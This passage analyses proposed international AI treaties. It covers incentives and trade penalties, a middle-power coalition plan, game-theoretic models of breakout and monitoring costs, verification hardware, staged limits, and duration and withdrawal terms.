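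The MIRI Technical Governance Team would use similar incentives to support a much stricter treaty. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. Besides denying chips to outsiders, members would ban AI services developed outside the coalition and restrict exports of raw materials for AI hardware. If these measures failed, they could add visa bans and wider economic sanctions. The ban on services would also protect members' companies from less careful competitors, so those companies might be less likely to lobby against the treaty.

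These offers would appeal most to countries with little computing power. Such a country would give up an option it might never have used and get access to machines it couldn't afford. A country that already had 100,000 advanced chips would have little use for shared ones, and joining would open its own to inspectors. The MIRI team answers that most countries with many chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

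Scher and colleagues likewise expect that a coalition led by those two countries could attract nearly all the others. That seems plausible, because an outsider would have no other great power to turn to. If only one of the two joined, outsiders could turn to the other for chips, markets and protection, and the same penalties would be much weaker.

Rewards can also spread the abilities that a treaty is supposed to limit. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and they worry that an AI agency could leak secrets in the same way. To reduce this risk, they propose that each country's own regulator inspect its companies, so that international staff see less.

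The risk that a country will join, take the benefits and leave depends on what members share. If they let it use computers in a monitored facility, they can watch the work and cut off access when it leaves, but if they train its engineers, it keeps the skills. Sharing computing power is therefore safer than giving technical help in building AI, although help with inspections or cybersecurity would be less of a concern.

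Members also have to agree on how to divide the rewards. In Nordhaus's example, three countries share a gain of 300, and a majority can decide who gets what. They might start with 100 each, but two could agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on without end. He leaves such payments out of his model for this reason. An AI treaty with a fund or shared computers would need a rule for dividing them that a majority couldn't easily rewrite.

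### What penalties cost the members

Nordhaus's tariff benefits the countries that impose it. A small tariff can push down the prices that foreign sellers charge, so the importing country gains as long as nobody retaliates. Most sanctions hurt both sides. For example, Nordhaus mentions that European measures against Russian energy companies would probably raise energy prices in Europe. Similarly, members that banned a good foreign AI service would deprive their own companies of it.

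In the earlier example with a joining cost of 4.5, each member still imposes a loss of 1 on each outsider, but may now gain or lose by doing so.

| Effect on a member of penalising one outsider | Members needed before the rest follow |
|---|---|
| Gains 0.3 | 3 |
| No effect | 5 |
| Loses 0.3 | 6 |
| Loses 1, because the outsider retaliates in full | 7 |

Early members suffer most from retaliation because they face the most outsiders. In the last row, a country that joined alone would lose 4.5 from its restraint and another 9 in trade disputes with the other nine countries. Members could avoid this by waiting to impose penalties until enough countries had joined. China could also retaliate in a way that hurts more than a tariff, such as withholding rare earths.

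Trade law may also be an obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that it would probably allow the trade restrictions they propose, because existing agreements let governments limit trade to protect life, health or essential security. But the restrictions might have to pass a necessity test at the World Trade Organization, which would consider how much they reduced the risk and whether a milder measure was available. A tariff on all goods would be harder to defend. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to permit such a tariff and forbid retaliation, but many countries that might later face the tariff would have to agree to the change.

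A narrow penalty is easier to justify but weaker. Nordhaus considered a tax on only the carbon emitted in making imports and found that it did little to attract members. American coal-fired power stations, for example, release a great deal of carbon dioxide, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax at foreign borders would barely affect them. A ban on foreign AI services would likewise have little effect on a country that built AI mainly for its own army and companies.

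### Could a penalty outweigh the winner's advantage?

The race model of Roussel and colleagues can give a rough estimate of the penalty needed. Suppose two equal states are in a race where the winner gets everything, and one of them thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival pauses, it gets 0.50 of the value of a safe win by pausing too and 0.57 by racing, so a penalty must be worth more than about 7% of a safe win to make it pause. If its rival is racing, the penalty must be worth about 22%. The penalty must therefore be about three times as large to make this state pause first as to make it follow a rival that has already paused.

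Even 7% of the value of a safe win could be enormous. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year, or about 0.1% of its economic output in 2011. Over ten years, that adds up to 1% of one year's output. It would outweigh the gain from racing only if a safe win were worth less than about 14% of a year's output, and American officials talk as though winning would be worth far more than that.

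A much harsher penalty might work in theory. If a near-total embargo cost a country 10% of its output every year for ten years, it would deter racing as long as a safe win was worth less than about 14 years of output. But the other members would have to maintain the embargo for the full decade and bear their own losses from it. And a country that expected to win within a year would expect only one year of losses, so the embargo would deter it only if a safe win was worth less than about 1.4 years of output. After winning, it might be able to offer its AI in exchange for an end to the embargo, or no longer need foreign trade at all.

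A small penalty can still persuade a government that is almost worried enough to pause. If the same state thought a catastrophe would be 1.5 times as bad as a safe win would be good, it would gain only about 0.01 by racing against a paused rival, so a penalty about a seventh as large would be enough. Trade pressure and new evidence of danger could therefore persuade a state together even if neither would alone. Countries with no realistic chance of winning have no winner's advantage to give up. Their choice depends on more ordinary losses, such as export sales and control over their data centres, which trade penalties and shared computing power could plausibly outweigh.

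## Could a coalition start without the United States and China?

In late 2025, the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture published *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes starting a coalition without the United States and China and using trade to press them into joining. The coalition's founders would be middle powers, meaning other states with enough economic or industrial weight to matter collectively. But trade penalties are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that could win an AI race.

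The paper leaves most of the rules on AI itself to existing drafts, such as the one by Scher and colleagues, which begins with the United States and China. The middle-power plan reverses that order and focuses on how a coalition could grow while it has few members.

### Why middle powers might want to begin

A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), explains why middle powers would want to start a coalition. It argues that once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing. It predicts that without an international agreement, one superpower will dominate the world, a losing superpower will start a war before it is too late, or AI will escape human control. A middle power can't compete in such a race and can't stop it alone.

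A country could ally itself with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer force it to.

The wager is worse than it looks because all of these conditions must hold. Suppose a government thinks its patron has a 60% chance of winning the race, an 85% chance of keeping control if it wins, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 70% chance of respecting its allies afterwards. The wager then has only about a 29% chance of succeeding.

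Some governments may still prefer to align with a superpower. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that full alignment with one superpower is an unacceptable threat to sovereignty for some countries but brings others security and domestic benefits. A separate Chatham House analysis adds that an aligned country could get guaranteed access to AI and avoid the expense of developing its own specialised role in the supply chain.

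Even a government that dislikes the wager may not want to join a coalition against its patron. Suppose that joining would halve the chance of the wager paying off if the coalition failed, from 29% to 14%, because the patron would be less friendly. If the coalition had no chance without this country, joining would make sense as long as it gave the coalition at least a 17% chance of success. But if the coalition already had a 30% chance, the country could stay out, keep its patron's goodwill and enjoy the safety if the others succeeded. Its membership would have to raise the coalition's chance to about 42% before joining was worthwhile. Few countries could make that much difference, so the coalition also needs penalties for staying out. (All these percentages are invented.)

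### From a threshold to economic isolation

Under the proposal, the agreement would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Before then, governments could show one another they were willing to take part without provoking a superpower or imposing costly sanctions that were too weak to work. This threshold would protect early joiners much more than the 2023 draft by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, which any two countries could have brought into force.

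Once the agreement was active, members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The import restrictions could hurt members immediately, because the leading AI services come from American and Chinese companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Broad import restrictions would make that much harder.

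The penalties would then rise with the danger. The agreement would set red lines for AI research outside the inspection system and attach a penalty to each, starting with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, so outsiders would know what to expect and no member would have to act first. The authors also expect this to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

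The threshold protects middle powers from being bound before enough others join, but it can't protect them from the superpowers. Once the agreement took effect, the coalition as a whole would be going first. Its members have little frontier AI to give up, but they would risk their trade and alliances.

The hope is that growing membership will eventually persuade the United States and China to join too. Each could badly weaken its rival by joining, so neither would want to be the last one outside. At first, though, the penalties might affect the two unequally. China already has to manage without many of the best foreign chips and machines, so losing Dutch equipment and Korean memory could set American companies back more than Chinese ones. China would then have a reason to stay outside while the coalition slowed its rival, and Washington would have a reason to treat the coalition as serving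 Chinese interests.

### Who could meet the 20% rule?

The rule is easier to meet for economic output than for population. The approximate shares below use 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, with output converted at market exchange rates.

| Group | World output | World population | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
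| The same group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 7% | 27% | No |

India has about 18% of the world's people. Without it, the rich countries in the first row could add Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria and still reach only about 18%. They would need at least one other populous country, such as Pakistan or Bangladesh. India therefore nearly has a veto, although the rule doesn't mention it.

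India has given little sign that it would help found such a coalition. It was not among the first backers of the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, and in November it signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that India, South Korea and Singapore gain influence by delaying, hedging and aligning selectively with each side, which lets them mediate between competing systems of AI rules. India would immediately lose that influence if it joined a coalition against both superpowers.

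A coalition that barely met the rule would also have a smaller economy than the United States (about 26% of world output) and only a slightly larger one than China (about 17%). Its market would matter to both countries, but neither would depend on it for most of its trade.

### Would the members control enough chips?

The rule counts output and population, so a coalition could meet it without most of the countries that supply AI chips. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, but TSMC could keep making processors with the machines it already has. South Korea's membership would affect the superpowers sooner, because new AI chips need a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory, which South Korea produces. But the American company Micron also makes this memory and could expand production.

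The larger group in the second row would have much more leverage. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American chip industry with products including optics, measuring instruments, wafers, materials and production equipment. But the United States claims legal control over some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology, so it could contest the coalition's right to decide where that equipment goes.

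Taiwan would probably stay out, because it relies on the United States for its defence and could hardly join an embargo against it. Even if every supplier joined, the companion paper predicts that the superpowers would build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". The coalition could therefore delay their AI programmes, but it would have to secure an agreement before it lost its leverage.

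### A claimed right to strike first

In extreme cases, the proposal would let members treat especially dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. *Article XII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website makes a similar claim, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

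Many international lawyers would dispute this. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend the right to imminent attacks, but training a model is not an attack in the usual sense, and any danger from the model may be years away or never appear. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

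The coalition couldn't settle the dispute by writing its own definition into a treaty. The definition wouldn't bind outsiders, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

The threat might also fail to deter anyone. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the companion paper concedes that a nuclear red line against AI research would be vague and that a country couldn't enforce it in small steps. A superpower could therefore continue its research gradually, doubting that anyone would start a nuclear war over one more training run.

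### How the coalition could come apart

The United States could put pressure on coalition members one at a time. Suppose it can impose losses worth 40 a year on a coalition with 40 members. If it spreads them evenly, each member loses 1. If it aims them all at one country, that country loses 40. The coalition shares that loss only if the other members each pay the country about 1 in compensation. Even if the coalition imposes its own sanctions in unison, the United States can still offer the most exposed member an exemption and then move on to the next.

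Brookings expects the United States to put pressure on even a much milder project that only tried to make middle powers less dependent. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, restrict trade in semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage members. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling signatories of an American AI statement that they couldn't combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

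Access to AI can also disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Brookings reports that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. A middle power whose hospitals or army depended on such a model would find it hard to hold out for long.

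Many likely members are exposed to both superpowers. Japan, South Korea and most EU countries depend on American military protection, while China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia. The agreement would require these countries to threaten both superpowers at once.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises a ControlAI and Conjecture paper that matches this proposal. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Leicht credits the paper with being honest about what it would take for middle powers to stop frontier development, but he takes its demands as evidence that middle powers won't do it. Their governments have tight budgets and urgent problems, and he thinks they would distrust anyone who asked them to use their leverage for a global mission.

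A co-author of the proposal has conceded that its first version didn't deal with pressure on individual members, and has suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These would help hold existing members but could deter governments from joining, which would make the coalition harder to start. If American pressure does 8 units of harm to a member and the penalty for leaving would do 10, the member will stay and bear the 8. A government that foresees this will join only if membership is worth more than 8 units to it.

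The other reply is that members would have to be convinced of the danger. Washington can bribe a government that joined for prestige or better trade terms. It would have much more trouble bribing one that believed even a safe American victory would end its independence. That is probably right, but it means the treaty depends on a conviction it can't create.

A superpower that expects to win might also accept isolation. The proposal acknowledges that once leaders think superintelligence is close, they may put up with enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. It therefore calls for the coalition to act early, while diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough. One of its authors argues that even if the coalition acts late, harsh sanctions could slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. The same author would be surprised if a coalition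 formed quickly enough to avoid needing its stronger measures.

Middle powers are most likely to accept the losses once the danger is obvious, but by then the superpowers may be close enough to winning to ignore them. The plan works best if middle powers are alarmed well before the superpowers expect to win. A serious accident that harmed many countries, years before anyone was close to superintelligence, might alarm them early enough, but nobody can count on one happening.

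### Bargaining power instead of a ban

The Brookings paper, published in September 2026, also proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others work together, but to preserve their freedom of choice rather than to stop AI. Under this plan, which it calls "modular sovereignty", members would share expensive resources such as computing power and large training runs, while each country controlled how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

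Money is a serious obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public funds can provide only tens of billions. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure. The Brookings proposal therefore relies heavily on government purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and a binding promise to spend part of that with members' companies would give those companies a reason to invest.

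This plan largely avoids the first-mover problem. A few countries could begin with one project, such as Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI models for robots and industry, and admit others later. Members would have access to shared technology only while they contributed money, data or contracts. Nobody would have to wait for 20% of the world to join. But going first is easy because members don't have to limit anything, and the plan wouldn't slow frontier development in the United States or China.

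The two plans also differ on whether middle powers should use their exports as leverage. Brookings warns that using Dutch machines or Korean memory to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. The ControlAI and Conjecture plan requires members to withhold such goods and accept that confrontation.

An essay from the research organisation Forethought takes a position between these two. It advises middle powers to support the United States in return for access to frontier AI, and to make themselves hard to abandon by hosting data centres and investing in AI companies. If the United States cut them off anyway, they should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. They would demand a slowdown only later, if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance. But supplying either superpower speeds up the race in the meantime, and the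 essay concedes that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait.

Some of Brookings' measures would also help a ban coalition. Stockpiling advanced chips and using software that can move between cloud providers would make members harder to threaten. But the European computing centres in Brookings' plan are not due until about mid-2028, and Noetra's main model for robots is due around 2030. Noetra was meant to make Japan less dependent on the US government, but its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would itself depend on that government for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* doubts whether AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers if advanced models keep needing colossal amounts of power, chips and capital.

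The case for a ban assumes that superintelligence is possible and that whoever builds it will either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. It also assumes that the superpowers will give in to pressure before they are sure of winning the race to build it. If the first assumption is wrong, members would sacrifice their alliances and their access to useful technology to prevent something that was never going to happen. If the second is wrong, they would make the same sacrifice without stopping the race.

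The case for building capacity assumes that a country behind at the frontier can still have influence, because factories, data and customers will remain valuable. It also assumes that the superpowers will keep their systems under control without outside pressure, and that middle powers have until about 2030 to build their own. These assumptions are reasonable if AI progress levels off, but a better bargaining position in industrial robots would give a country very little influence if the companion paper is right about AI speeding up its own development.

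## Which monitoring, staging and exit terms make it safer to join early?

Any state that starts an agreement has to worry that another member will break out, which means returning to forbidden AI development, openly or in secret. A state that joins early is safe from a secret breakout only if it would detect the breakout in time to respond. It also has no reason to join unless it thinks the monitoring is worth the burden.

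Gan's model of a leader and a follower shows how long a paused country has to respond to a breakout. It also shows when the burden of the monitoring needed to prevent a breakout would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

### How long does a paused country have to respond?

In Gan's model, if the leader pauses and the follower doesn't, the follower needs longer to catch up than the original lead would suggest. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn.

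For example, suppose the follower is 60 units behind and gains 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But if copying always closes the same share of the remaining gap, it adds only 2 units a month once the gap is down to 15. The follower then needs about 12 months to draw level. (If research adds *a* a month and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*, catching up takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.)

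Gan's main example also has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. He took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring them. He calculated that copying would have to supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress to match those figures.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but a follower that cheats needs less time to close it as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would catch up in 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months after two.

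The leader's response window is the time a rival would need to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breakout, the leader could still respond in time if the breakout began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

### How much monitoring would each country pay for?

Gan gives both countries the same four payoffs:

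| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, he assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

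Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and it would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of discovering it in time. At that point its expected value is about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as complying.

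A shorter response window makes it harder to reach the 32% chance of detection that deterrence requires. If inspectors discover breakouts at an average rate of *m* a month, their chance of finding one within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the required discovery rate.

Each country must also be willing to pay for monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a joint race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monitoring rate, *m*, so they will pay for a rate of at most 0.056. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

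| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's game, the agreement is worth its cost through month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Doubling the cost of monitoring would prevent the agreement from ever starting, while halving it would keep the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8. The game doesn't apply after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

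The last worthwhile date also depends on how quickly the leader could restart after discovering a breakout. If restarting took one month, the date would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it took two months, to month 10.9.

### How safe would the early joiner be?

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two countries that had accepted monitoring could still race if each expected the other to.

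The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence also gives limited protection, because a country that did break out would still succeed about 68% of the time. This level of monitoring is enough to deter a rival with exactly these payoffs, but an early joiner can't be sure what its rival's payoffs are, so it might reasonably want a breakout to have a much lower chance of success. In this example, even if each country spent its whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still have about a 51% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain.

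Rivals that are more alike have less time before the follower catches up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement between them could start only if monitoring were cheaper than in the main example. If it cost half as much, the required window would fall to about 3.4 months, which is short enough for the agreement to start.

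However, Gan's model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which may exaggerate what a breakout achieves. In his simulation, a leader that waits for the whole 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced systems first after it restarts. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower's temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps as a military advantage.

A greater danger from AI could also make the agreement harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project scenario implies about an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With a risk that high, a leader that discovered a breakout would be better off waiting than joining a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, so inspections couldn't deter cheating. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race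 less deadly, and the agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

Safety research can make an agreement last longer in the main example. Gan considers a treaty that requires the follower to match the leader's safety work as long as both comply. If this reduced the chance of catastrophe during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, the agreement would be worthwhile through month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Both countries would have more to lose by cheating and would be willing to pay more for inspections. The requirement would help only if checking the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by no more than about 27%.

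### Harsher penalties, better detection and exposed secrets

A treaty could compensate for weak monitoring by punishing cheats more severely. But inspectors make mistakes, and a state that intends to comply also has to consider what would happen if they wrongly accused it.

The table below adds a fine to Gan's payoffs. It assumes that monitoring costs each member 0.5 and that a wrongly accused member pays the fine but stays in the treaty. The chances of detection and error are invented.

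| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Chance of fining an honest member | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine at which joining is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.4 | 50 |
| 12% | 10% | 21.8 | 10 |

In the first row, any fine between 2.6 and 10 deters cheating and leaves joining worthwhile. A fine of 12 would deter cheating but also keep honest countries out. In the last row, no fine does both, because inspectors are barely more likely to fine a cheat than an honest member. Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter cheating without making honest membership less attractive. Fewer false accusations also lower that fine, and they make honest membership more attractive.

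That advantage depends on how the detection improves. A more accurate instrument might make honest members safer at little extra cost, but more inspectors would cost more and see more secrets. According to Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. Gan's model leaves out this danger because it counts only the resources spent on monitoring.

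A register of chips would help inspectors under an AI treaty count a country's computing power, but a rival could also use it to choose which data centres to attack. Inspectors who watched a training run might learn how to reproduce it. These dangers are worst for a state that opens its facilities before its rival does, so it would be safer for both sides to disclose at the same time.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let members request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Inspectors could carry out up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But each one would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the draft, read literally, lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own site.

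A refusal would be a warning sign, and the two countries would have other evidence. Each would run its own verification programme and receive all the information the treaty's technical body collected. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures would make cheating harder, but Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that Washington and Beijing would fear sharing information with each other without restriction.

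Special hardware might reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an extra processor that could prove specific facts about how the chips had been used. A country could show that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the whole run, and it would always know which facts it was proving.

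Countries would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in every thousand would give inspectors about a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Countries would still need another way to track older chips that lack the additional processor. Commercial security designs also probably aren't strong enough to resist a determined government.

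### Leaving the first cheat with a smaller lead

In Aarne and Petrie's model of treaty stability, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, and either a catastrophe or losing the race is worth 0. Complying is better than cheating when

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable if the first state to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to about 56%, so the agreement survives only if cheating first gives a state very little advantage. Racing would never be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe were above 33% in the first case or 50% in the second.

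The same condition helps show whether a state that is already ahead would join. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rather race, because racing is worth 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1. It would prefer the agreement if the risk passed about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08. But the model treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic and can understate the temptation to race.

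The special chips could be used in two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the chips report what they are doing but don't prevent anything. In a ruleset agreement, they block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires the approval of all or most members.

The ruleset seems safer for an early joiner because its rival can't simply decide to ignore the limits. But if the rival secretly bypassed the locks, it could race while the early joiner's chips remained locked. Under a verification agreement, the early joiner could restart as soon as it discovered the breakout. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour verification, provided that members detect cheating quickly.

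All the chips would still be capable of forbidden work, so one violation could immediately start a race on both sides. A ruleset might be safer if a few hours of unrestricted AI development could produce a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie didn't consider that plausible in 2025.

Fudenberg and Koh found that cheating is more tempting when progress can stay hidden for longer. An early joiner therefore has good reason to prefer terms that reveal a breakout quickly and let everyone respond immediately, even if those terms do less to prevent one.

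### Can smaller steps build trust?

A state can also reduce its risk by starting with something less demanding than a full limit. Scher and colleagues outline six stages, which they present as one possible path rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to share limited information about chips and research.
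2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how each side uses its chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with its ceiling on training and its restrictions on research.
5. Countries use the time to work on AI safety and the social problems that advanced AI could cause.
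6. They develop superintelligence once they have solved those problems.

The safety channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles one part of the second stage. But both countries could keep building more powerful AI through the first three stages, and they would make nearly all of their sacrifices in the fourth.

The early stages could still make that sacrifice safer. If inspectors learned to count chips and recognise forbidden training before the limits began, they might need less time and money to detect a breakout afterwards. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps an agreement worthwhile for about a year longer. A country that gives accurate notice of its training runs also provides some evidence that its later declarations will be honest.

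Giving notice of a training run is weak evidence that a country will stop. A government gives up far less by giving notice than by cancelling the run, so even one that intended to race would have reason to give notice.

Dividing the limit itself into steps would test the rival's intentions better. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival races loses 0.4 compared with racing. If the two countries could divide the pause into ten equal steps, and each could stop as soon as the other failed to follow, the country that moved first would risk only 0.04 at a time. This works only if the gain from cheating is also spread across the steps. If most of the winner's advantage depends on the last few months of development, nine successful steps would be little evidence that the rival would take the tenth.

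Delaying an agreement could also make much more intrusive inspections necessary. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a system dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe merely by running, a treaty would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

Small steps are most useful when they shorten the time needed to detect cheating or commit both countries to the next limit. A chip count with a set date for the first cap on training would do both. Annual reports without such a date might improve relations between the two governments, but the race could continue while they reported.

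### How long should the limits last?

A time limit makes joining less risky for a state, because even a bad agreement will end. It can also limit how much a state gains by cheating. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause would end just as a follower that had cheated from the first day caught up with the leader. If inspectors then confirmed that the follower had complied, the countries could renew the pause. But computing power would have grown by then, so the second pause could last only about 8.6 months without weakening that protection. Later renewals would have to be even shorter.

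Finke proposes a longer term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the ceiling on training. The conditions for raising it would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

Finke defers these conditions because all the obvious ones have problems. Raising the ceiling after a period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but safe use of today's systems doesn't prove that more powerful ones would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its judgement or resent its power. None of the treaties he surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

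A fixed end date also gives developers a reason to collect chips and plan large training runs while the limits still apply, so that they can start training as soon as the limits end. The agreement might therefore do little to slow them down in its last year, and companies would know when to lobby for its end.

What happens if members disagree about continuing an agreement matters as much as its end date. Finke's agreement ends unless members choose to extend it. That makes it the safer choice for a state that fears being trapped, but a state that wanted to race would only have to refuse an extension. MIRI's draft has no end date, and the Executive Council must agree unanimously to amend it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place, which makes the draft the safer choice for a state that fears its rival will lose interest.

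### Should members be able to leave early?

MIRI's draft makes leaving very difficult. A state may withdraw only if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During its 12 months' notice, it must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, under the other members' supervision. After it leaves, the other members could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

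A country that left the treaty would not regain its freedom to build AI. This would reassure a prospective member that expects others to leave, but alarm one that thinks it might want to leave itself. The terms would also be easier to enforce against a small country than against the United States or China.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that members could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, require several countries to keep renewing the licences that chips need to operate, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Each of these would reduce the danger of a rival's departure but would also give other countries power over a member's economy.

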